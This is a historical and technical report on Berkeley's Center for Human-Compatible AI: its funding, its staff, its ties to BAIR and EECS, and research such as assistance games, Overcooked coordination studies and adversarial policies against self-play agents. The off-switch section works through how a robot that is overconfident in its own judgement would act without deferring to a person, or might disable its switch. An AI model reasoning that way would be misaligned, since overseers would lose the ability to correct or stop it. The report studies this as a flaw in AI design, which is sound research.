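# The Center for Human-Compatible AI within UC Berkeley's AI Lab and EECS Department, 2016 to 2025

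## What were CHAI, BAIR and EECS, and how were they connected?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how people can keep control of AI systems as the systems grow more capable. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched it in August 2016 and directs it. CHAI is part of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), a much larger lab whose members mostly work on making machines better at seeing, reading, planning and moving. The Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) employs most of the Berkeley professors in both groups and grants most of their students' degrees.

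The EECS department, the BAIR lab and the CHAI center control different things, but outsiders can easily confuse them because some of the same people belong to all three. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, is an EECS professor, a co-director of BAIR and a member of CHAI's faculty. CHAI's aims also put it in an odd position within BAIR.

### What CHAI set out to change

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unreliable behavior today or a loss of human control later. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system act as the people it serves want. Much of the worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted, the objective is misspecified, and a more capable system will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

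In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) uses the example of social media companies, which set their algorithms to maximize users' "engagement". He says this led to a drift toward extreme content that nobody had asked for. He calls any design with a fixed, fully known objective the "standard model" of AI, and he includes reinforcement learning in it, along with search and planning.

Under CHAI's proposed replacement, the machine's only aim is to help people get the future they prefer. It starts out uncertain what that future is and treats human behavior as evidence. The mathematical version is the assistance game, first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine both work to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them at the start. The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to let someone switch it off, since the attempt suggests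 that it has misread what the person wants. Russell conceded that a machine that wrongly becomes certain of human preferences can still resist being switched off.

So CHAI wanted to rebuild the foundations that most of its Berkeley colleagues were using, rather than offer them a safety feature to add to their work.

### Who controls what at Berkeley

Students earn their degrees from the EECS department, which offers both a master's and a doctorate in computer science, according to UC Berkeley's *Computer Science*, an archived guide for 2021–22. According to a UC Berkeley department handbook, EECS has its own graduate admissions officers, and its chair answers to the university's chancellor, who appoints the chair on the dean of engineering's recommendation after the faculty have given their views. A computer science student who comes to work on AI safety with Russell therefore applies to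 EECS and receives a degree from it.

EECS admits students, but in practice the lab has a large say in who gets in. Russell refers to a BAIR admissions committee and notes that several of CHAI's professors sit on it, so the AI faculty do at least some of the choosing. *Admitted to Berkeley?*, a 2018 blog post by someone who had gone through the process, describes the visit days as an EECS event but takes its figures on AI applicants from Trevor Darrell, BAIR's director.

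Labs and centers have narrower powers. The University of California's *Research Units* sets the rules for organized research units, which support research across departments. These units can run facilities, train students and raise outside money, but they need special permission from the university's president to teach courses for credit. CHAI's graduate courses therefore carried ordinary computer science course numbers.

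The same rules define a "laboratory" as a body that serves several departments. If nearly all of its professors come from one department, it counts as a departmental laboratory and falls outside the scheme. A "center" is a small unit devoted to a designated field, and a chancellor can also approve a center without organized-unit status. By those definitions, BAIR looks like a departmental laboratory and CHAI like a small center, though the formal status of each is unclear. Their formal status probably matters little. The professorships and degrees were in EECS, the floor space and company partnerships were in BAIR, and CHAI had its donors' money and a research program.

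### A lab as young as the center

BAIR was about as new as CHAI, and probably took its name in 2016, within months of CHAI's launch. It succeeded the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC), a computer vision and machine learning group. The developers of Caffe, the group's deep learning software, recorded the change in an undated note, *BVLC -> BAIR*, when they replaced the old name throughout their documentation. The new name was in use by November 2016, when Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) gave BAIR as their affiliation in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. According to the encyclopedia article *Pieter Abbeel*, Abbeel became BAIR's co-director that same year.

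Sources credit several people with founding BAIR. Facebook AI (2019) called Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who also worked for Facebook, a founding director. Embedded Vision Summit's *Trevor Darrell*, a 2025 speaker biography, credits Darrell with founding the lab and lists him as still co-leading it. *Pieter Abbeel*, from CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, lists Abbeel as co-director. CHAI's *Our People* credits Anca Dragan, a robotics professor and one of CHAI's founding investigators, with helping to found BAIR and places her on its steering committee. At least one professor was therefore building both the lab and the safety center at about the same time.

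BAIR was several times CHAI's size. An undated description by the lab, reproduced on Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, lists over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students working in computer vision, machine learning, language processing, planning and robotics. It also lists "human-compatible AI" as a cross-cutting theme, alongside multi-modal deep learning and links with other sciences. BAIR thus publicly endorsed the subject in CHAI's own terms, though a line in a blog's introduction is weak evidence of the lab's commitment to it.

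Part of BAIR's support came from industry. In 2019 it opened the BAIR Open Research Commons, where company researchers work with Berkeley students and their advisers. Facebook AI named Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing as fellow partners. It planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years and intended to make the results public. Microsoft Research also joined, and it quotes Professor Dragan praising the partnership.

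### The founding grant

CHAI's money came from somewhere else. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that counts advanced AI among the possible causes of global catastrophe, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Russell led it. A principal investigator is a professor formally responsible for a funded project, and the founding group of co-principal investigators and collaborators had seven members:

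- at Berkeley, Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths
- at Cornell, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern
- at the University of Michigan, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja

To support himself and his students, Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision. It knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial amount soon.

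Open Philanthropy funded the center to build the field of AI safety as much as to support a research agenda. It hoped that a center at a major university would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, give people already in the area more time for it, and "solidify the place of this work" within mainstream machine learning and AI. It judged Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. These reasons come from the donor's own account of its gift, which Berkeley staff reviewed before publication. The account is good evidence of what the parties hoped for, but it doesn't show what happened.

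Unusually, the funder recorded a prediction it could check later. It gave a 50% chance that, after two years, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation in the field reasonably good. Spread evenly, the grant came to about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would have had to find nearly as much again from other sources to reach $2 million. The grant was also below the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought a fully funded center could spend in its first year, and far below the roughly $7 million a year he had in mind for later.

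It is not publicly known whether the forecast came true. Russell's account of the center's first four years gives the numbers of people, papers and talks but not annual spending, and the other half of the forecast depended on the private opinion of the funder's advisers.

### Shared floor, shared staff

Russell wrote in 2020 that CHAI was "intentionally embedded" in BAIR's new quarters at Berkeley Way West, a campus building. He said that CHAI's graduate students valued the center's informal side, including daily contact with BAIR's faculty and students, even more than its seminars and courses. The arrangement also suited CHAI's strategy, because Russell wanted the new model to become normal in mainstream AI rather than stay within what he called a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. That would have been harder for a center in its own building.

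Sources differ on how much space they shared. Russell put the facility at 14,000 square feet. The trade publication Fierce Sensors' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research* gave 27,000 before the opening, and Education Snapshots' *University of California, Berkeley College of Engineering*, a design-industry profile, gives 22,000 for the whole eighth floor. The figures may cover different areas, such as desk space or the full floor. The trade report and the design profile both put the occupants at more than a dozen faculty and 120 students.

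The lab was due to open in the summer after the Commons began, which would be 2019, and the pandemic sent everyone home the following spring. The two groups would have shared the new floor for less than a year, so the 2020 claim about daily contact there is based on a short period. Russell qualified his own sentence about the embedding with "until COVID-19", but CHAI kept the description. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, again called the center "embedded within" BAIR. The word is CHAI's own, used in documents that present the center at its best.

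CHAI and BAIR also shared an administrator. Mark Nitzberg, a computer vision specialist who came to Berkeley from Amazon, has been both CHAI's executive director and BAIR's head of strategic outreach, according to CHAI. The person who ran the safety center day to day also represented the larger lab to outsiders, which suggests that the lab was not embarrassed by its safety researchers.

### Why a charity hired people for CHAI

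Some of the people who worked for CHAI were not on Berkeley's payroll. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organization, to hire contractors and part-time staff to help the center. Open Philanthropy explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that its impression was that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already done web development and event coordination for CHAI, and the plan also allowed for research engineers, programmers and illustrators.

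That impression came from a donor's explanation of a grant, the wording of which BERI's staff reviewed, but the practice lasted. CHAI lists Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, as working within the center, while BERI employs him. The model also spread to other groups. Open Philanthropy later recommended $59,400 to BERI to support Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley and $30,000 to support the group of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student. Because BERI employed some of the people working at CHAI, the center's university payroll is a poor guide to how many people worked for it.

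### Size and money after the founding years

By September 2020, Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. Roughly 25 of the 30 researchers were PhD students. If those students had all been at Berkeley, they would have made up about a fifth of BAIR's 120 students, but CHAI also had branches at Michigan and Cornell, and the count does not separate the sites.

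The 2022 report repeats the 2020 headcount word for word, including a phrase about the center's "first four years", so it is not a new count. Its new material covers mid-2020 to the end of 2021, a period in which Russell recorded 8 new graduate students, 8 new affiliate faculty and 1 new postdoc. Russell wrote that CHAI "continued to grow" in the year to spring 2023, with 3 postdocs, 4 affiliates and 2 graduate students joining. Four students finished their doctorates in the same year. On those numbers, the center gained postdocs and affiliates while its number of PhD students fell slightly.

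CHAI continued to rely on donors after its five-year founding grant ran out around 2021. In both 2022 and 2023, Russell wrote that it was supported by gifts from independent donors who shared its aims, but his summaries didn't give amounts. In October 2022 the National Science Foundation funded a workshop on provably safe AI for 51 people, the first CHAI had held with government support. Unlike BAIR, with its corporate Commons, CHAI depended on people who already thought its problem was important. This gave it more freedom to pursue unfashionable theory, but also made it more vulnerable if those donors lost interest.

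There is little public information about CHAI for 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 its website still showed the May 2023 progress report. A month later CHAI listed ten faculty, including two newer Berkeley professors, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who apply AI to health and social questions. The list also still included Nitzberg as executive director, an assistant director, and a group of research fellows, several of them working under Russell. But parts of it were out of date. It described the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to move to Princeton in July 2018, and Chang as still finishing a postdoc at Microsoft. CHAI clearly still existed ten years after its launch, but the list is too outdated to show how many people were working there.

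## Which Berkeley professors took part, and in what roles?

Besides Russell, four Berkeley professors played important roles in CHAI's early work: Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Tom Griffiths and Sergey Levine, who studies how robots learn. Their involvement varied, and could include a title at CHAI, a grant for safety research, shared supervision of CHAI students, and papers written with those students. Dragan had all four, while Levine had a grant and papers but apparently never a title.

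### Anca Dragan

Dragan joined the EECS faculty around 2015, after earning a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon. She runs the InterACT Lab, which develops algorithms for robots that work with and around people. She has roles in both CHAI and BAIR, according to Edge, a website of scientific essays and conversations.

Her research was close to CHAI's central idea. In December 2023, Dragan (2023) said in *Optimized Misalignment* that she hadn't worried about robots' objectives early in her career because robots "just didn't work". Around the time DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, she became concerned about how people would specify goals for machines that were getting better at achieving them. She began to treat the reward as something hidden in a person's head, much as the assistance game does.

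She also did much of the supervising. CHAI lists her as an adviser to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with Abbeel and Russell, and to Lawrence Chan and Micah Carroll, with Russell. In CHAI's 2022 report, Russell counted 54 papers by the center's researchers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and Dragan was an author of at least nine.

### Pieter Abbeel

Abbeel has taught at Berkeley since 2008 and directs its Robot Learning Lab. He became known for deep reinforcement learning for robots, which relies on the kind of fixed reward that Russell wanted AI researchers to give up. He was also a founder of CHAI. TerraSwarm, a Berkeley research project he worked on, announced his role within days of the launch in *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), and Russell still called him a co-principal investigator in April 2022. In 2016,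 the year CHAI opened, Abbeel was helping to lead both CHAI and BAIR while working as a research scientist at OpenAI, then a new AI lab and now the maker of ChatGPT. He also worked at OpenAI in 2017.

Safety was one of his interests, though probably not the main one. His biography on CHAI's website lists it last, after five areas of machine learning. His CITRIS biography has a similar list without safety, and mentions the study of AI's influence on society instead.

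Abbeel co-wrote at least eight papers in CHAI's 2022 report, four of them with Dragan. Some had little obvious connection to safety, such as SUNRISE, a method that improves reinforcement learning by training several models together. CHAI's paper count therefore includes work that Abbeel's group would probably have done without the center. He also supervised students whom CHAI counts as its own, including Thanard Kurutach (with Russell) and Olivia Watkins (with BAIR's director, Trevor Darrell).

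### Tom Griffiths and the study of human behavior

Griffiths was the psychologist among the founders. At Berkeley he directed the Computational Cognitive Science Lab and the Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences. His research compares people's behavior with the best possible solution to the problem they face.

CHAI needed that expertise because a machine can't infer preferences from behavior without some theory of how people act on their preferences. Researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often. In the standard version, the probability that a person takes action *a* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is how much the person values the result and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

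Dragan called this assumption useful but "completely wrong" as a description of people. She said her group had found that a tiny error in the wrong part of the human model can produce a catastrophic error in the reward the machine learns. The group's more hopeful finding was that, under certain conditions, a better human model guarantees a better reward model. The main condition is that the probability of a person's behavior be log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means the logarithm of that probability has a single hump as the parameters vary. Dragan thought real people probably come close to meeting this condition but do not quite meet it.

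Dragan and Griffiths guided Jaime Fernández Fisac, a doctoral student who applied cognitive science to the assistance game. Earlier methods for solving the game treated the person and the robot as perfectly rational and able to agree on a plan beforehand. According to CHAI, Fisac and his colleagues instead used models in which the person is trying to teach and the robot knows it. For example, when someone exaggerates a movement to make a point, a robot that recognizes the demonstration may learn the right lesson instead of the wrong one it would learn by taking the movement literally. The results suggested that robots designed this way were more competent partners.

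Griffiths later moved to Princeton. CHAI doesn't date the move and still lists him among its faculty, though he was no longer part of the Berkeley community that CHAI's students valued. Tania Lombrozo, the other psychologist on the faculty list, was also due to move to Princeton. If she did, CHAI no longer had a psychologist among its core faculty at Berkeley. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, was an affiliate, CHAI's term for researchers connected with the center but outside its faculty. Griffiths advised Vael Gates, who completed a Berkeley doctorate in 2021, so either he kept working with Berkeley students for a time after his move or the move came late.

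### Sergey Levine

Levine joined EECS in fall 2016, according to TWIML AI's podcast guest biography, *Sergey Levine*. CHAI had launched that August with its investigators already chosen, which may be why he wasn't one of them. In September 2026 CHAI did not list him as faculty or an affiliate, and none of its current or former doctoral students named him as an adviser.

Russell's 2022 report nevertheless includes Levine among "fellow CHAI members". The phrase comes from a news item about a paper by the student Adam Gleave, where it introduces Gleave's co-authors. It looks more like a loose description than a record of an appointment. Levine did work with CHAI people. He co-wrote Gleave's paper and another with Russell, the student Michael Dennis and others on generating training environments automatically, and he shared a large safety grant with Dragan.

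### Grants to individual professors

That grant was one of several that Open Philanthropy, CHAI's founding donor, recommended for particular Berkeley professors.

| Date | Recipients | Amount | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| October 2017 | Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Misspecified objectives in robots |
| November 2018 | Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Robustness and interpretability |
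| 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Robustness and learning human values |
| February 2025 | Dragan's InterACT Lab | $775,000 | Not given | AI agents that work with people |

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes the terms of the first grant. Levine and Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start by studying how a badly specified objective leads a robot into undesirable behavior, whether subtle or obvious, but they could change direction. Open Philanthropy wanted to draw leading researchers into AI safety so that younger ones would follow.

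Abbeel's grant was for work with Tamar, another machine learning researcher, on generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples. *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, a notice from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives the aims as robustness, or reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, and interpretability, or making a system's decisions understandable to people. The grant would pay for doctoral students and summer undergraduates. According to Open Philanthropy, Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and EECS, could also use his grant to fund students. One of his topics was how to combine different people's preferences.

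Each of these three grants came to between $360,000 and $385,000 a year. Together they totaled $3.7 million, two-thirds of the founding grant to CHAI, and the 2025 gift brought the total to about $4.5 million. Professors could get this donor's money for safety research without a title at CHAI, as Levine did. But the "safety" label covered a wide range of work. Work on robust classifiers, for example, would have fitted easily into an ordinary machine learning lab. Open Philanthropy also funded a software engineering benchmark by Koushik Sen, a Berkeley professor with no listed role at CHAI, under the same heading of risks from advanced AI.

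### A wider circle

More of Berkeley's computer scientists took part as CHAI affiliates. The September 2026 list included Steinhardt; Dawn Song, who works on computer security and deep learning; the roboticist Ken Goldberg; and the theorists Nika Haghtalab and Lijie Chen. Song and Steinhardt had written papers with Dan Hendrycks, a CHAI doctoral student, by 2021. CHAI also had affiliates from Berkeley's philosophy, economics and sociology departments.

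The joining dates are incomplete, but four of the eight affiliates whom Russell recorded as joining between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 were Berkeley professors: Haghtalab, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe in computer science, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Hardt and Abebe now have posts at research institutes in Germany, though CHAI still lists both. Haghtalab's biography on the CHAI site describes her as a professor at Cornell, although its heading correctly puts her at Berkeley.

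Emma Pierson and Serina Chang joined as faculty rather than affiliates. Pierson also belongs to BAIR, and both have ties to Berkeley's program in computational precision health. Pierson's entry has an invitation for students to apply in fall 2024, so she had probably joined CHAI by then. Titles at CHAI are a poor guide to who at Berkeley worked most directly on AI safety. Neither Pierson nor Chang mainly studies the loss of control of advanced AI. Steinhardt is only an affiliate, but his research is much closer to CHAI's original subject because he studies reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps between the reward it receives and what people want.

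Some professors took part by co-supervising students, without holding a title at the center. CHAI lists students whom Russell supervised jointly with Claire Tomlin, Sanjit Seshia and Jiantao Jiao, Berkeley professors who are on neither its faculty list nor its affiliate list. Darrell, who advised Watkins with Abbeel, isn't on either list.

### Jobs in industry

By the mid-2020s Dragan, Abbeel and Levine all had major jobs outside the university. Dragan had also worked outside the university earlier. An undated biography, *Anca Dragan*, says that while she was an assistant professor she was also a staff research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo, where she advised the team that predicted traffic and planned the car's movements.

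In December 2023 Dragan announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. She said that AI's growing capabilities had persuaded her to work on alignment in industry as well. Two months later the technology news site TechCrunch reported that she would split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley, so her leave seems to have been only partial. In July 2025, in the abstract of her conference talk *What to optimize for*, she described her work on making Google's Gemini model useful and safe. The InterACT Lab continued, and Open Philanthropy's announcement of the February 2025 gift to the lab, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, described Dragan as its leader, though she was also a senior Google employee by then.

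Abbeel joined Amazon in 2024, when the company licensed the technology of Covariant, a robotics startup he had co-founded, and hired its team, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. His job there was to build more capable AI. When Amazon announced a new San Francisco lab for AI agents, it gave his title as "Amazon Scholar, Robotics". In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put him in charge of the team that builds the company's base model, the general system underlying its AI products, and said Abbeel would keep working on robotics. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) still described him as a Berkeley professor, as did GeekWire in 2026, when Amazon closed the San Francisco site but kept his research group going. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for software engineering whose weights anyone can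 download. Amazon Frontier Model Research, the group Jassy had asked Abbeel to lead, wrote the announcement.

Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI models for robots. The company launched in 2024, according to the robotics conference RoboBusiness, and lists him on its team. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in an interview as both a co-founder and a Berkeley professor. Levine was still speaking for the company in May 2026, when he discussed the data robots need in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026). It is unclear whether he took leave from Berkeley.

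All three kept their Berkeley titles after taking these jobs. The titles don't show how much time they still gave to students, but CHAI's student list gives some indication. Carroll, who started in 2020, names Dragan as an adviser, and Jakub Grudzien Kuba, who started in 2022, names Abbeel. Of the six doctoral students who started in fall 2023 or later, none names Dragan or Abbeel. Three name Russell and the other three name no adviser, so Dragan and Abbeel may have taken on more students than the list shows.

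## What did the shared students and papers produce?

CHAI's students and their advisers worked out the mathematics of assistance games. They also ran experiments in which AI systems trained only with each other failed badly against unusual opponents or alongside human partners. Researchers from several Berkeley groups wrote much of this work together, partly because students often had advisers in more than one group.

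### Courses, seminars and joint supervision

In spring 2016, a few months before CHAI opened, Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. Two more courses followed, according to Russell's 2020 report. In fall 2018 Russell and Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher, taught one on controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In spring 2020 Russell taught Foundations for Beneficial AI with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. CHAI also held a technical seminar and an interdisciplinary one each week.

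Jaime Fisac got involved through the 2016 course and became a regular at the seminars. He finished his doctorate in 2019, spent a year at Waymo and became a professor at Princeton. Rohin Shah was studying programming languages at Berkeley before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in fall 2017. He started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest that had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020, and then took a job at DeepMind.

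Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell, Dragan and Abbeel advised together, accepted a professorship at MIT that would start in fall 2021, after a year at Facebook. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university with a job talk about misalignment and CHAI's new model of AI. Micah Carroll was working with Dragan and Abbeel in 2019, the year before he began his doctorate with Dragan and Russell. In 2022 he, Hadfield-Menell and both advisers published a paper on how recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, can change what their users want.

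These are CHAI's own success stories, so they don't show what happened to a typical student. The 2023 report is more useful because it covers everyone who finished that year. Of the four graduates, one went to DeepMind, one to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, one to the new AI safety research company FAR.ai, and one to a postdoc at BAIR.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to the assistance game

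The center's best-known theory grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system starts with someone's behavior and works out what reward would explain it, rather than learning to earn a given reward. Russell helped start this line of work in 1998, and Abbeel later used it to train machines from demonstrations.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two problems with having a robot watch people, infer their reward and pursue it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never finds out where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot gets too hot.

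Their solution was the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward. Formally, the game has:

- a set of states *S*, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function *R* that depends on them
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over starting states and preferences
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less

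The game starts with a random state and a random preference θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state *s*, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The best pair of strategies earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Finding the best strategies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard. In this game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of a state and a preference. The robot can therefore play perfectly using just the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

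They also proved that a person who knows a robot is learning from them should sometimes do the task less well. In their example, a person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

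The team tested the idea on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences per condition. Robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The "person" was also a program, and the theory of perfect play assumed that both players could agree on their strategies beforehand, which the team admitted was unrealistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Dhruv Malik, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and others, presented a faster way to solve such games. In its cooking task, the simulated person sometimes waited instead of picking up an ingredient, only to avoid misleading the robot about the recipe.

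### When would a robot let someone switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to shutdown. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the robot doesn't.

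| Robot's choice | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *p* | 6 − 10*p* |

A faultless person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 4 more than acting. If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10, or 6 − 10*p*. Deferring is then better than acting only if *p* is below 0.4.

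The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. In this example, a robot that leans toward acting should defer whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain the action is good therefore gains nothing by deferring, even to a faultless person, and loses something if the person can err. The paper's example of justified disobedience was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

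The weak point is that the robot compares the person's error rate with its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. Under the true odds, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. Russell conceded this weakness in 2020, when he called the game only a partial solution.

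Making robots as uncertain as possible wouldn't fix this. A robot that has no information about what people want can't choose a useful action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty did more harm when more actions were available. They also acknowledged that their model treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

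*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by other researchers, called the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors unrealistic, and gave a general solution for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covered the case in which the players can't see everything that matters. At Berkeley, Smitha Milli, another student whom CHAI's courses had attracted, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on how obedient robots should be. They found that the robot that performed best was neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell concluded that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users.

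### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether even a crude model of human behavior would help an AI system work with real people. Its co-authors included Dragan, Abbeel and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley, and Griffiths, who was at Princeton by then.

They were worried about self-play, in which an AI system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Self-play had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes it easier to win. In a cooperative game, a system that counts on a perfect partner can do very badly when the partner plays badly. In their example, a system chooses a path that should earn the team 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and the team earns 1.

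The team built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The game had five kitchen layouts, some so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games per layout, and trained a program to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an AI cook with this program as its partner. For comparison, they trained one cook by self-play and another with a population of AI partners.

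Both comparison cooks did very well when paired with their own kind and much worse with a simulated person. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of AI cook. The cook trained with the imitation human scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (*p* = .01 against self-play and *p* < .01 against population training).

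The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the comparison cooks usually kept going one way around and collided repeatedly with people until the people gave way. The cook with the human model could lead or follow. It did less well in the two layouts where the imitation of people was poor.

Another possible explanation was that the human imitation was more erratic, so the AI learned to handle a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and later work gives it some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an AI cook designed to handle many ways of sharing the work played the ring layout with 25 people and scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. But the variety has to include what people want. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation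 with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a cook trained with a varied pool of partners, none of which preferred tomatoes. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the cook added onions and ruined the order.

The game may have been the study's most lasting product. *BCR-DRL* (2024) called Overcooked a standard benchmark for cooperation between people and AI, and *CooT* (2025) still used it, having people cook onion soup with a series of AI partners.

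### Beating strong players with strange moves

Self-play also had problems in competitive games. An opponent's bad moves can't hurt a perfect player, but trained neural networks aren't perfect. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, including Russell and Levine, looked for opponents that could exploit their flaws.

The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, without access to the runner's internal workings. The new blocker never learned to stand up and lay on the ground in contorted positions. The runner lost to it 86% of the time, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

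To find out why, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but beat the contorted one in 99%, so seeing the opponent was causing the failure. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone didn't explain it. The attack was less reliable in sumo, where falling over means losing. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring and did very well against one victim, but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others.

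Further training protected the runner from that blocker. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that could beat the runner, this time by physically getting in its way.

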